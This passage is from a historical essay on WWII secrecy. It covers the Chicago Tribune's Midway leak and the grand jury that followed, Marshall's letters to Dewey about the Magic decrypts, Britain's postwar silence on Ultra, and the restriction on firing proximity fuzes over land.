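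Maloney checked the government's press code, which seemed to allow the story, and telephoned his Washington bureau chief, who agreed. He did not ask the censors. Several other newspapers also ran the article. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Midway Story Never Ends* (2007) quotes the Washington Times-Herald's headline, "U.S. Knew All About Jap Fleet".

The article did not mention codes, and Nimitz had already partly revealed American foreknowledge by saying that his forces were ready for the attack. The article added a detailed list of Japanese ships and the claim that the Navy had known the Japanese plan beforehand. Pilots or prisoners could have identified the ships after the battle, and Johnston told Thomis that submarines watching Japanese harbours could have reported the fleet's movements. But submarines could hardly have discovered how the Japanese had divided their ships among three forces,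 or that the raid on Dutch Harbor, in Alaska, was a feint. An intelligence officer would therefore have suspected codebreaking.

### Matching the errors

Admiral King's staff at first suspected the Office of Naval Intelligence because the article cited it. Commander Arthur McCollum, who ran the office's Far Eastern section, cleared himself by comparing the article with an uncorrected copy of Nimitz's message. Ship names had been garbled in transmission, and the Tribune had misspelled them in the same way. The copies in the Navy Department's files had been corrected, so the writer must have seen the message elsewhere.

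The FBI later prepared a side-by-side comparison for the prosecutor, William Mitchell. The ships appeared in nearly the same order, in groups with the same names. Some errors, such as "Choda" (probably Chiyoda), would have been very unlikely if Johnston had compiled the list from a reference book.

On the morning of 8 June, Johnston told a group of admirals that he had done just that, and had also used conversations aboard ship. That afternoon he admitted to Admiral Russell Willson, King's chief of staff, that he had lied, and said he had found the list on a desk and copied it.

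In August he partly returned to his first story. According to the transcript of his testimony, *In re Investigation of Chicago Tribune* (1942), he said he took only a few unfamiliar names from the scrap of paper and deduced the rest. He said Japan had only five useful carriers left, so he had listed the best four in the striking force. He reached five by assuming that the Americans had sunk Shokaku and Zuikaku in the Coral Sea, but both had survived. His method could have produced the right carriers by luck, but it did not explain why so many other details matched.

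### The case against the Tribune

President Roosevelt was furious and, by one account, considered sending marines to occupy the Tribune's building. On 9 June Navy Secretary Knox asked Attorney General Francis Biddle to seek indictments under the Espionage Act of 1917. Roosevelt and Knox had other reasons to dislike the newspaper. Its publisher, Robert McCormick, had opposed Roosevelt for years, and Knox owned a rival Chicago paper. The Tribune had also published details of secret American war plans three days before Pearl Harbor.

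Biddle gave the case to Mitchell, a former attorney general. Mitchell (1942), in *Memorandum of William D Mitchell on Newspaper Article of June 7*, advised against any charge that required proof of intent to harm the United States, because the journalists had only wanted a scoop and no jury would believe otherwise. One clause of the act required no such proof and punished anyone who wilfully communicated a document or note about national defence to a person "not entitled to receive it".

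Even under that clause, the government had to show that publication was unauthorized. The press code was voluntary and restricted reports about enemy ships only when the ships were "in or near American waters". An official at the Office of Censorship thought the article had broken the spirit of the code but probably not its letter. War correspondents were under stricter rules only because they signed an agreement to submit their work to the Navy, and Johnston had never signed one. Knox told Biddle that the order requiring a signature had not yet reached the Pacific Fleet. According to HistoryNet, Johnston did not sign because an officer forgot to ask him to.

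Mitchell called the situation "a beautiful mess". The Navy had told Johnston orally to submit his articles, and he had done so with his Coral Sea reports. He said he had assumed his editor would clear the Midway story too.

Prados (2017), a historian who published forty documents on the case, explains that prosecutors also could not show that Maloney knew the information came from a secret document. In a longer report in July, Mitchell concluded that both journalists were lying but that prosecuting them would be a mistake. A jury might blame the Navy's carelessness as much as the newspaper.

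Assistant Attorney General Wendell Berge agreed on 27 July. He called the journalists' conduct "despicable" but thought the public would never understand the case, because showing that they had broken the law required a technical explanation. He suggested asking the Navy for its judgment.

Mitchell had already proposed a simpler response in his memorandum of 17 June, the Justice Department's *Censorship of Articles Written by Press Correspondents* (1942), which pointed out the gap in the rules. He wanted the services to require every correspondent to submit every article, and the press code to restrict the naming of enemy forces as well as friendly ones. These changes could have prevented a similar leak without drawing attention to the first.

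### The grand jury

Biddle went ahead anyway, announcing on 7 August that a grand jury in Chicago would investigate the article and decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial. Prados says the Justice Department had by then dropped the espionage charge against Johnston, while HistoryNet says Johnston and Maloney were both still targets.

Over four working days from 13 August, Mitchell called seven naval officers and five journalists as witnesses. Johnston told the jurors that he would never have hurt the men he had sailed with, and that his own son was in the Australian army. Knox had promised that naval codebreakers would then explain why the article was dangerous, but King had refused to let them testify. On 19 August the jurors declined to indict anyone.

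HistoryNet attributes the grand jury's refusal to indict mainly to the missing witnesses. It says the jurors were astounded that they were asked to indict without learning what harm the article had done. That was probably important, but Mitchell had doubted the case even when he expected to have full evidence. The jurors gave no reasons, and they had also heard that naval officers let a reporter live in quarters where they had secret messages.

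The testimony remained sealed for more than seventy years. Carlson and several historical and press organizations asked a court to release it. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge in Chicago ruled for them in June 2015, noting that the government had identified no specific harm from disclosure. The government appealed. Justia's *Carlson v. United States* (2016) reports that the government conceded no reason for secrecy remained but argued that judges lacked the power to release grand jury records for historical interest. The appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one in September 2016, and the transcripts became public that December.

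### How punishing a leak can confirm it

To prosecute, Mitchell had to prove that the article was harmful, but the harm depended on an inference that most readers had not made. He wrote that naval intelligence officers would see the implications quickly, while "laymen would not". To persuade a jury, he would have had to explain the implications, "at the cost of further advertising our success in breaking the Japanese code".

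A public investigation could confirm the secret before anyone testified, because a government is more likely to investigate a story that has exposed a real secret. Suppose a Japanese officer who had read the article thought there was a 20% chance that the Americans were reading his navy's code. If the Americans were four times as likely to convene a grand jury when they were reading the code as when they were not, Biddle's announcement should have raised the officer's estimate to 50%. The feud between Roosevelt and McCormick would have weakened this inference, since the president might have wanted to prosecute the Tribune even over a harmless story.

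Biddle's announcement also led to more publicity. Time's *Navy v. Tribune* describes how the Tribune responded with a nine-column defence, which revealed that the Washington dateline was false and that Johnston had recently been on the Lexington. These details suggested to readers that the leak had come from a warship in the Pacific rather than from Washington.

Some of the people who condemned the Tribune revealed more than it had. On 5 July the broadcaster Walter Winchell told his radio audience that "intercepted messages" had twice changed the fate of the civilized world, and he mentioned the Coral Sea and Midway. Two days later, he wrote in his newspaper column that the Tribune had allegedly claimed the Navy decoded Japan's secret messages. The Tribune had made no such claim. Winchell was an officer in the Naval Reserve, which made his version more believable. OSS Reborn reports that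 Representative Elmer Holland repeated the secret in a speech in the House.

According to Vic Socotra's *None Dare Call It*, Nimitz's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, and Jasper Holmes, another naval intelligence officer at Pearl Harbor, blamed much of the later publicity on officials in Washington who had pushed for an indictment. By Axelrod and Iliev's rule, the officials should have considered only the extra risk a prosecution would create, because they could not undo the article. A conviction would have helped mainly by deterring other newspapers, but Mitchell doubted he could get one, and an acquittal might have encouraged editors to take more risks.

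King had been as angry as anyone in June, but by August he saw that testimony from codebreakers would do more harm than good. It would have been better to realize this before Biddle's announcement. The Navy withheld the witnesses afterwards and so avoided explaining the secret in court, but the failed prosecution still drew publicity.

Ignoring the leak would also have been risky, since other reporters might have concluded that they could safely publish similar stories. But the Navy could punish people without explaining its reasons in public. It revoked Johnston's press credentials, which kept him from covering the rest of the war, and King blocked his medal. King also told Nimitz that he was putting Seligman's career in "escrow". Seligman never served in a combat zone again, though his injuries may have been the main reason. General Marshall also acted privately in 1944, when he asked Thomas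 Dewey, the Republican presidential candidate, not to reveal the codebreaking.

### Did Japan notice?

The FBI tried to find out whether any Japanese in the United States could have taken the news home. A ship carrying diplomats and other Japanese civilians left New York on 18 June as part of an exchange. According to Prados, the FBI found that the Washington embassy staff had seen only the New York Times, which had not printed the Tribune's report, and that the consular staff from Hawaii had seen no newspapers. But about 500 other Japanese had been living freely or in various camps before they began gathering in New York on 7 June, and the FBI admitted that those at liberty could have read anything. All the passengers had left before Winchell's broadcast and the grand jury, so they could have reported only the original article. The FBI's inquiry also could not rule out that a neutral diplomat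 had bought a newspaper and passed it on.

The main evidence that Japan did notice is a change to JN-25 on 15 August. The U.S. Naval Institute, drawing on Layton's memoir, says Japan also changed "virtually all" of its other codes and ciphers, and that American codebreakers needed nearly four months of round-the-clock work to read the navy's operational messages again. The codebreakers at Pearl Harbor believed the leak was responsible. If they were right, the leak caused a serious loss, because those months covered most of the fighting for Guadalcanal.

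The change was not unusual, though. Japan had last changed the code shortly before Midway. On 15 June, King told the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, that the version which had revealed the Japanese fleet was already out of use. The Tribune had therefore revealed that the Americans had read a code Japan had just replaced, though a Japanese officer who understood the article should have worried about the new version too. Three days later, Mitchell wrote that the Japanese had "not yet changed their code". Both statements can be true if Mitchell meant that Japan had not changed the code again since the article.

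According to HistoryNet, Japan began the war with a version the Americans called JN-25(B) and ended it with JN-25(P). If each letter stands for one new version, Japan introduced one about every three months on average. The August version came about ten weeks after the previous one, which was slightly early but not unusual.

The timing also makes the grand jury an unlikely cause. Biddle announced it only eight days before the change, and Japan had to print new books and deliver them to ships across the Pacific. At most, the announcement could have led Japan to start using books that were already in place. American marines landed on Guadalcanal the same day, which gave Japan a more ordinary reason to hurry, since the marines might have captured codebooks there. The original article appeared ten weeks before the change, so it could have been the cause. A regular schedule for JN-25 does not explain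 why so many other systems changed at about the same time.

Carlson is certain there was no connection. Rosenberg-Douglas (2017), in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code*, quotes his argument that Japanese naval leaders never realized their code had been broken, because they would then have replaced JN-25 with "a totally different system". Their keeping JN-25 is good evidence that the article did not convince them, but weaker evidence that nobody in Tokyo read it. A navy that was only slightly worried might have changed its codebooks early and kept the basic system, much as the German navy kept Enigma after the agent's warning of 1943.

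HistoryNet goes further and says that the story did no damage. It relies partly on a later letter in which Knox explained that King had withheld the witnesses because the Navy "had just again successfully broken the Japanese code". This is hard to reconcile with a code change on 15 August that took months to overcome. Knox may have been thinking of the version introduced before Midway, which had gone out of use four days before the witnesses were due. His letter explains why the Navy wanted silence, but it cannot show that the August change was harmless or unrelated to the Tribune's story.

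A routine change is still the most likely explanation. These historians cite no Japanese document that mentions the article, and Japan kept the same basic system even though the secret had appeared in newspapers and on the radio. It still used JN-25 to send Admiral Yamamoto's itinerary the following April.

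## The 1944 election, the Pearl Harbor inquiry and the end of secrecy

In the autumn of 1944 Japan's diplomats were still using the cipher system that the Americans had been reading before the attack on Pearl Harbor. President Roosevelt, whose opponents blamed him for the disaster, was running for a fourth term against Thomas Dewey, the Republican governor of New York. The best evidence of what Roosevelt's government had known was in the Magic decrypts. Dewey could not quote them in a speech, and the administration could not publish them in its own defence, without revealing to Japan that the Americans had broken its cipher. Voters therefore had to judge the president's conduct without seeing them.

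The only official account of the attack was the report published in January 1942 by a commission under Justice Owen Roberts. It blamed Kimmel and Short but did not mention the decrypts.

### Marshall's two letters

In September 1944 Navy Secretary James Forrestal warned the White House that an army officer had told Dewey's staff the administration had known of the Pearl Harbor attack in advance. Dewey was expected to make a major speech about it. According to CIA's *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*, a study of General Marshall's dealings with intelligence, an appeal to Dewey on the president's behalf would have looked like an attempt to silence an opponent, but an appeal behind the president's back might have angered Roosevelt. Marshall told Admiral King that the business was "loaded with dynamite" and, with King's agreement, chose to write to Dewey himself.

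Colonel Carter Clarke, the head of the Special Branch, took the first letter to Dewey in Tulsa, Oklahoma. He wore civilian clothes and had orders to hand it over only if he and Dewey were alone. In the letter, dated 25 September, Marshall asked Dewey to read on only if he would tell nobody what it contained, and otherwise to return it without reading further. A copy is in NSA's files.

Dewey returned the letter for two reasons. He had noticed the word "cryptograph" and suspected that the letter would tell him things he already knew, which he might lose the right to use if he promised silence first. He also did not believe that Marshall would write to a presidential candidate without Roosevelt's knowledge. According to HistoryNet, Dewey told Clarke he already knew that the Americans had read Japanese codes before Pearl Harbor and that at least two of those codes were still in use. He added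 that Roosevelt ought to be impeached.

Dewey's first objection was a good one, because under the original terms Marshall could have silenced a critic by telling him what the critic already knew. In the second letter, dated 27 September, Marshall asked Dewey to keep secret only what Dewey did not already know and did not later learn from someone else. Marshall also gave his word that neither Roosevelt nor Secretary of War Stimson knew about the letters. He wrote that the only people who did were King, seven officers responsible for the security of military communications, and the secretary who had typed them.

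Clarke delivered this letter in Albany on 28 September. Dewey insisted on sharing it with his adviser Elliott Bell and on keeping a copy under lock and key. The text in NSA's files shows how much Marshall told them:

- The Americans had built a copy of Japan's diplomatic cipher machine, and the codes "involved in the Pearl Harbor events" were still in use.
- Their main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe was the reports that Hiroshi Oshima, the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, sent to Tokyo after meeting him.
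- Decrypts had put American ships in the right place at the Coral Sea and Midway, and were now telling submarines where to wait for Japanese convoys.
- The Allies were also reading German codes, and the British government's most secret sources were at risk.

Marshall also gave an example of how easily a source could disappear. Agents of the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, had secretly searched Japanese embassy offices in Portugal without telling the army. Japan then changed its military attachés' code worldwide, and more than a year later the Americans still could not read the new code.

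Dewey said nothing in public about the codes, and Roosevelt won the election on 7 November. The second letter had left Dewey free to use what he had learned from other sources, so his promise to Marshall does not fully explain his silence. Marshall may have persuaded him that the danger was real. Dewey also had a political reason to keep quiet, because the White House could have accused him of helping Japan.

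### A necessary appeal, or protection for a president?

HistoryNet presents the episode as a case of patriotism overcoming politics. Marshall had strong military reasons to write, because Japan was still using the diplomatic cipher and the war in the Pacific would last almost another year. He probably exaggerated when he said that the "least suspicion" would destroy the source almost at once. Japan had kept its naval code after the Tribune's article and Winchell's broadcast. But Japan would have found it much harder to dismiss a presidential candidate who described the cipher in a campaign speech than a broadcaster.

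The letters also created some risk, because they gave Dewey and Bell a fuller account of Allied codebreaking than many generals had. But Dewey already knew the most dangerous fact, so telling him why it mattered was probably safer than leaving him to decide without knowing.

*New Truths About Old Elections*, an essay on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, argues the opposite, that Roosevelt knew of the attack beforehand, did nothing, and won in 1944 only because secrecy kept voters from finding out. The decrypts do not support the claim that he knew, since none named Pearl Harbor as the target.

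A more modest complaint, that Roosevelt's government handled its intelligence incompetently, is harder to answer. Voters had good reason to ask whether it had, even if Roosevelt did not know about the attack beforehand. The congressional inquiry later found serious faults in who had received the decrypts and what Washington had told Hawaii. Roosevelt might have lost votes if Dewey had been able to make that case in October 1944, though nobody can say how many.

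Marshall, too, had a personal stake in what Dewey said, because the Pearl Harbor investigations concerned his conduct. He told Dewey that the decrypts had made "no reference whatever" to Japanese intentions toward Hawaii until a message that the Americans read on 8 December. Dewey had no way to check this account, which left out Tokyo's requests for reports on the ships in Pearl Harbor, requests that a critic would have wanted to know about.

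The evidence suggests that Roosevelt was not behind the letters. According to the CIA, Marshall told Harry Hopkins, the president's adviser, about them only in late October, and Hopkins then told Roosevelt. The Washington Examiner's *Memo reveals how much FDR 'hated' foe Thomas Dewey* quotes Hopkins's record of the president's reply, that his opponent "must be pretty desperate" even to think of using such material. This account comes from Roosevelt's own circle, but it fits what Marshall had told Dewey.

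Marshall could therefore have been right to make the appeal even if Roosevelt benefited from it. The unfairness came from the secret itself, because the people whose conduct was in question also controlled the evidence.

After the election Marshall sent his intelligence chief, General Clayton Bissell, to show Dewey still-secret decrypts about Japanese convoys. Dewey then offered to help prevent further debate in Congress about Pearl Harbor. Marshall declined, saying he had already embarrassed Dewey enough.

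### Congress makes Magic public

The press learned of the letters in September 1945, just after Japan's surrender. Marshall told President Harry Truman that he could release only part of the text, because some paragraphs concerned British interests. Truman suggested giving the papers to the press the next day to "stop all the demagogues", but Marshall still held them back.

In December 1945 the Joint Congressional Committee decided to release the text of Marshall's letters despite his protests. He had to read them into the record, and American newspapers printed them widely. The CIA dates his testimony to 1946, but *Pearl Harbour Muddle*, a newspaper report of 10 December 1945 on Papers Past, already describes the committee's decision.

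Publication could no longer help Japan or Germany, but it endangered the British plan to keep Ultra secret after the war. NSA's copy of the text, taken from the record of the hearings, includes Marshall's statement that the Allies had broken "other codes, German as well as Japanese". Aldrich (2004), in *Policing the Past*, a study of British official secrecy, reports that the exposure of Magic dismayed British officials, who expected an enterprising historian to ask next about German ciphers. Hardly anyone asked about them for almost thirty years.

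### Why the British stayed silent

On 19 April 1945, before Germany had surrendered, everyone cleared for Ultra received an order never to reveal, mention or hint at it, or to write or lecture about it. The National Archives' *Instructions of 19 April 1945* records that the order came from Group Captain Winterbotham, who later broke it.

Aldrich found two main reasons in the British files for keeping Ultra secret after the war. Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, wanted to protect its methods for use against future enemies. It also feared that Germans who learned about Ultra would say they had not been "well and fairly beaten", much as German extremists after 1918 had exploited the myth that traitors at home caused the country's defeat. Deutsch adds that revealing Ultra might have exposed the Allies to accusations of disloyalty for hiding it from the Soviet Union, and might have led the Soviets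 to improve their own ciphers.

Protecting methods was the strongest of these reasons, because it did not depend on how Germans felt about the war. But it was a better reason for hiding how Bletchley had worked than for hiding that it had read Enigma at all. The British hid both. In July 1945 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which coordinated British intelligence, advised that the existence of this source should "NEVER be disclosed".

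Officials doubted that locking up the files would be enough. Historians would soon be able to compare captured German orders with Allied ones, and might notice that the Allies had reacted too quickly to have relied on spies. The government therefore planned to tell its official historians about Ultra, order them to leave it out, and vet their books and the memoirs of anyone else who knew. But according to Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation* (1988), most of the official historians who wrote about the war's strategy and campaigns were never told about it.

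Churchill wanted to print wartime telegrams in his history of the war, but GCHQ worried that the Soviets might use the published words to break other British traffic from the same day, as Bletchley had done with guessed text. Menzies, the head of MI6, explained the danger over dinner in June 1948, and Churchill agreed to paraphrase the telegrams, though the arguments had not impressed him.

### Who was still using Enigma?

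Another common explanation for the silence is that other countries went on using Enigma after the war, unaware that Britain could read it. Aldrich writes that various developing countries, especially in Africa, used Enigmas and similar machines for diplomatic messages until the machines wore out around the 1970s. His source is a 2002 talk by the historian David Kahn.

Some accounts go further and say that Britain sold or gave captured Enigmas to these countries so that it could read their messages. The Enigma specialist Mark Baldwin looked for evidence of this and found none, according to ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* He and other experts knew of only two possible cases: thirty machines that reached Israel, and one that a collector had obtained from Argentina. Enigmas from Africa or the Middle East almost never appear in museums or at auctions, which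 would be surprising if governments there had used many of them.

ScienceBlogs also asks how Britain could have read such messages if it had destroyed its bombes in 1945. This objection is weaker, because War History Online's *Code-Breaking Machines Were Not Destroyed After WWII As Previously Believed* reports that GCHQ kept 50 bombes and 20 Enigmas until 1959. Britain therefore had the means to read Enigma, but this does not show whose messages it read. The lack of documents does not settle the question either, since GCHQ would have had good reason to keep such files closed.

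The firmest evidence comes from East Germany. *The Last Days of the Enigma*, a declassified NSA history, says that East Germany used the machine until 1955, by the end only for police messages in Berlin. The Americans read these messages, most of which were about fire damage and minor arrests. The history suggests they wanted to know whether the East Germans had noticed the tunnel that Western intelligence was digging to tap their telephone cables. The US Navy last ran its bombes in 1956.

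So at least one government kept using Enigma for ten years after the war while a Western agency read its messages. This helps justify keeping the secret into the 1950s, but it does not show that many countries used Enigma, that Britain supplied the machines, or that there was still much to protect by 1974.

### How the secret came out

| Year | What appeared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | A Polish book on the breaking of Enigma | Few people outside Poland noticed |
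| 1972 | John Masterman's account of how Britain had controlled German spies | It left out Ultra, but careful readers could tell that the British had had some way to check what the Germans believed |
| 1973 | A French book on Enigma by Gustave Bertrand, a former intelligence officer | It attracted little attention in Britain and America |
| 1974 | Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* | The secret became famous |
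| 1977 | The first British release of decrypts | Historians could begin to check Winterbotham's claims |
| 1979 | The first volume of Hinsley's official history | The government gave its own detailed account |

Official resistance to disclosing Ultra had weakened by 1974. In 1968 Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside MI6, had published memoirs that made British intelligence look foolish, and some officials wanted the public to hear about a success. Anthony Cave Brown was also close to publishing his own book on Ultra, so banning Winterbotham's might have delayed disclosure by only a year.

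The government kept its codebreaking methods secret even after it stopped hiding the codebreakers' success. It planned for the official history to describe what intelligence had contributed but not how the codebreakers had obtained it. In 1988, Campbell noted that all the official files on Bletchley's cryptanalysis were still closed.

### What historians had got wrong

Before 1974, historians of the war often explained Allied decisions using cover stories the Allies had invented. If an air force reported that an aircraft had found a convoy, a historian had no obvious reason to ask who had sent it there. Deutsch admitted that he and his fellow historians had often relied on these stories without knowing it.

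This distorted their judgement of commanders. An Allied general who seemed to have guessed his opponent's plan might have read it the night before, and a German general who seemed careless might have had little chance against an enemy who knew his plans. Deutsch expected that as historians learned more about Ultra, the reputations of German commanders would rise and those of their Allied opponents would fall. Histories of the war at sea suffered most. Michael Howard, one of the official historians, thought the Battle of the Atlantic was "unintelligible" unless the reader knew that each side had been reading the other's signals.

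Some writers then overcorrected. Campbell describes early claims that Ultra had won the war and that historians would have to rewrite everything, along with conspiracy theories such as the story of Coventry. By 1988, however, most historians thought that Ultra had been decisive in stopping Rommel in 1942, in the Atlantic, and in the deception that protected the Normandy landings, but that the Allies' greater economic and military strength had decided the war.

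Historians still disagree about how much time Ultra saved. Campbell suggests many months and arguably more than a year, while Hinsley thought the Normandy landings might have had to wait until 1946. MyJoyOnline quotes John Ferris, a historian to whom GCHQ gave access to its archives, as saying that Ultra brought victory several months sooner and that any larger claim is "just unrealistic". The estimates depend heavily on how well the Allies would have adapted without Ultra.

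The wartime precautions have made the question harder to answer. Recipients had to return Ultra messages for destruction, so the files of Allied armies and army groups contain none. A historian who finds a reconnaissance report in those files often cannot tell whether it led to an attack or only hid Ultra's role in one.

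## Weapons the enemy can pick up: the ban on proximity fuzes over land

To protect the secret of the proximity fuze, the Allies fired it almost entirely over water until late 1944, so that duds would sink. Gunners could not retrieve a shell that failed to explode behind enemy lines, as an officer could burn an Ultra message after reading it. An enemy who found the shell would have the device itself, which no cover story could explain away.

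### How the fuze sensed a target

The fuze in the nose of the shell sent out a continuous radio wave, and a nearby aircraft reflected some of it back. Because the shell and the aircraft were approaching each other, the returning wave had a slightly higher frequency, just as a siren sounds higher as it comes closer. NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, a history from the American standards agency that developed such fuzes for bombs and rockets, explains that the two waves combined in the fuze's circuit to produce a third signal at the difference between their frequencies. If the fuze transmits at frequency *f* and closes on its target at speed *v*, the difference is about 2*vf*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. At 100 megahertz and 450 metres a second, this is 300 hertz, which a small amplifier could easily pick out.

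The signal grew stronger as the shell approached. When it reached a set strength, it triggered a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that acted as a switch. The thyratron released the electricity stored in a condenser, which fired the detonator.

The shell also had to burst in the right place. The Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, a reprint of American reports from 1945 and 1946, explains that most fragments fly out sideways. The designers used the body of the shell as the aerial, which made the fuze most sensitive to the side and least sensitive straight ahead. A shell that was going to miss therefore burst as it passed the aircraft, while one on course to hit got closer before bursting. Over land, the ground reflected the fuze's radio waves, so an artillery shell could burst at a chosen height above troops in trenches, even at night or on a hillside.

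None of this was new in principle, and British researchers had already designed a suitable circuit. The hard part was making it survive being fired from a gun. Baxter (1968), in *Scientists Against Time*, the official history of Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency, says that a naval shell accelerated at about 20,000 times the force of gravity and spun up to 475 times a second, so a radio tube weighing less than an ounce had to withstand a force of more than 1,000 pounds. To test components, Merle Tuve's team dropped hearing-aid tubes from a roof, fired bullets into lead blocks with tubes mounted on them, and shot parts out of a homemade gun.

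The fuze's designers eventually used the force of firing to power it. The battery contained a glass capsule of liquid that broke when the gun fired, and the shell's spin spread the liquid over the plates. In some models, a drop of mercury short-circuited the detonator until the spin forced the mercury through a porous wall, by which time the shell was clear of the gun.

### How much better was it?

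Gunners had previously used time fuzes, which detonated the shell after an interval set before firing. According to Baxter, errors in range and timing could put the burst anywhere along a thousand feet of the shell's path. Experts estimated in 1940 that good anti-aircraft fire brought down one aircraft for every 2,500 rounds.

In January 1942 only 52% of the new fuzes worked in a test at the Navy's proving ground, but that was enough for the Navy to order production. That August the cruiser Cleveland fired at three radio-controlled target aircraft over Chesapeake Bay. Johns Hopkins APL reports that four proximity bursts destroyed them all.

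In 1943, the fuze's first year of combat, naval guns fired 36,370 anti-aircraft rounds, according to NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons. The 25% of rounds with proximity fuzes accounted for 51% of the kills, so each was about three times as effective as a round with a time fuze. The Navy reached the same ratio from its ships' action reports. Allen, in a popular history of the fuze, cites a Navy study that found a ratio of about four, and a developer's estimate that the fuze destroyed 278 aircraft where time fuzes would have destroyed 46. The developer's ratio of six seems too high, since better radar and gun directors were arriving at the same time.

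The expected gain against soldiers was larger. Tests on targets in trenches suggested the fuze could make long-range howitzer fire ten times as effective.

Even late in the war, only 70–80% of new fuzes worked properly. Some of the rest burst too early and left little to find, but others were duds. Anti-aircraft models had a self-destruct device for shells that missed, but it could fail too. An army firing thousands of rounds over enemy territory would sooner or later have left a fuze for the enemy to pick up.

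### The rule and the airmen's fear

The US Navy had first priority for the fuzes, followed by the British navy, the US Army and the British army. After the cruiser Helena shot down a dive bomber with them on 5 January 1943, ships in the Pacific used them regularly. Johns Hopkins APL says that the Allies waited about six months longer in the Atlantic and Mediterranean, partly because they thought the Germans were more likely than the Japanese to have coastal equipment that could detect or jam the fuze's signals.

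The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the committee of British and American service chiefs, prohibited firing the fuze wherever the enemy might recover one. Allen attributes the rule largely to General Henry Arnold and other leaders of the US Army Air Forces, who feared that Germany would copy the fuze and use it against their bombers. When a dud fired from a ship landed on Sicily in 1943, headquarters sent a patrol to find it.

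The airmen had good reason to worry. If anti-aircraft guns were causing half of the Allies' bomber losses, copied fuzes that made those guns three times as effective would have doubled total losses. Germany had far fewer bombers over Allied territory, so the Allies would have suffered much more than Germany if both sides had the fuze. Baxter adds that Germany might have passed the design to Japan, whose aircraft were the main targets of the American fuzes.

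The rule may not have been absolute. According to NavWeaps, two American destroyers fired some proximity-fuzed shells at Japanese positions on Tarawa, a Pacific atoll, on 20 November 1943, and so prevented a counter-attack that could have killed thousands of marines. Firing the shells would have broken the rule as other accounts describe it, but the danger was small. The island was tiny and the Americans captured it within days, so the Japanese had little chance to send a dud home. The claim about the counter-attack is much harder to accept, because ordinary shells were also falling on the defenders and cutting their telephone lines.

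### The exception for flying bombs

In the autumn of 1943 the Allies learned that Germany was preparing to attack England with V-1s, small pilotless aircraft carrying explosives. One of Tuve's staff brought details back from London, and his colleagues hung a full-size model between two towers in New Mexico. They found that a V-1 would trigger the fuze and worked out which version to use. The Combined Chiefs then relaxed their rule, and a shipment of fuzes reached England three months before the first V-1 arrived.

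The attacks began in June 1944. In the second week of July the British moved their guns to the Channel coast, where they fired out to sea. This protected civilians from falling shells, and most duds sank. A dud that landed in Kent would have fallen among friendly people, so the risk of exposure was much lower than on a battlefield the enemy might capture.

Baxter reports that over the last four weeks the guns destroyed 24%, 46%, 67% and 79% of the V-1s they engaged. On the last day of heavy attacks, radar detected 104 V-1s. The guns brought down 68, fighters 14 and balloon cables two, while 16 fell short of the coast and four reached London.

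The fuze was only part of the reason for the guns' success, because they also had a new American radar, the SCR-584, and an electrical device that calculated where to aim. The gunners used the fuze throughout those four weeks, so the rise from 24% to 79% probably came more from practice with the whole system than from the fuze alone. But the exception was clearly worthwhile, because it saved many lives at little risk to the secret.

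The Combined Chiefs also allowed use of the fuze to defend the artificial harbours off Normandy and the port of Cherbourg, but the expected German air attacks did not come. The Chiefs still refused to let artillery use the fuze against German troops.

### Who lifted the ban, and when

General Ben Lear, whom Baxter names as chief of the US Army Ground Forces, pressed for the fuze's release. The Combined Chiefs agreed after studying how quickly Germany or Japan could copy the fuze. Accounts of what happened next differ, because the Germans attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December, before the new shells were in general use.

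| Account | How the fuze came into ground fighting |
|---|---|
| Baxter | The Combined Chiefs approved general use on 25 October 1944. The release date was first 24 or 25 December, then 16 December because of the German breakthrough. Howitzers first fired the fuze on 18 December. |
| Allen | The Combined Chiefs approved use over land on 25 October. An artillery colonel used the fuze without permission on 16 December. Eisenhower asked for clearance on 19 December and received it two days later. |
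| WW2DB | Eisenhower insisted on using the fuze, and the ban ended within two days of the German attack. |
| NavWeaps | General George Patton ordered its use against the Pentagon's instructions, to keep the Germans from reaching Liège. |

The Combined Chiefs made the main decision on 25 October. Baxter gives Admiral King much of the credit, because he was willing to expose a Navy secret to help the army. The exact release date is less certain. The breakthrough began on the morning of 16 December, so it could have caused the release to be moved to that date only if the change was made retroactively. Most likely, the chiefs approved the release in October and planned it for Christmas, and Eisenhower had it brought forward between 16 and 21 December, while a few gunners were already firing the fuzes.

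The story about Patton is the weakest. His army was south of the German advance, and Liège was to the north. His famous letter about "the new shell with the funny fuze" is dated 29 December and describes killing 702 Germans trying to cross the river Sauer. Ross, in *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, cites Patton's memoir as dating these deaths to the night of 25–26 December. By all of these accounts, the ban had ended by then.

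Ross, an American combat engineer, believed he had seen the fuze in use at Simmerath, in Germany, several weeks before the offensive. He had noticed shells bursting at a remarkably even height, and a gunner told him that a magnet in the nose set them off. This is weak evidence, since the crew could have been using time fuzes skilfully and the gunner could have been teasing him. But Ross could still be right, because Sons of Liberty Museum's *Ardennes, Battle of the Bulge*, which reproduces the US Army's official history, says that a very few artillery battalions in the First Army had already fired the new ammunition by 16 December.

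The same history calls claims that the fuze halted the Germans "grossly exaggerated". About 210,000 rounds were on the Continent that month, but most were for anti-aircraft guns. Artillery used them on only a few occasions before the Allied counter-attack in early January, usually at night or in bad weather. Baxter thought the fuze had contributed materially to stopping the advance, and Allen cites an estimate that it had killed as many as 2,000 Germans by 23 December. The Army's historian is more reliable here because he was describing the whole battle, while Baxter was writing the history of the organisation that had built the fuze. Individual bombardments could still have been as terrible as Patton said.

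### The jammer and the captured shells

At Bush's request, Winfield Salisbury built a jammer that made shells explode about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40, according to WW2DB. Bush kept this vulnerability even more secret than the fuze itself, because he thought the armed services would never use the fuze if they knew how easily it could be jammed.

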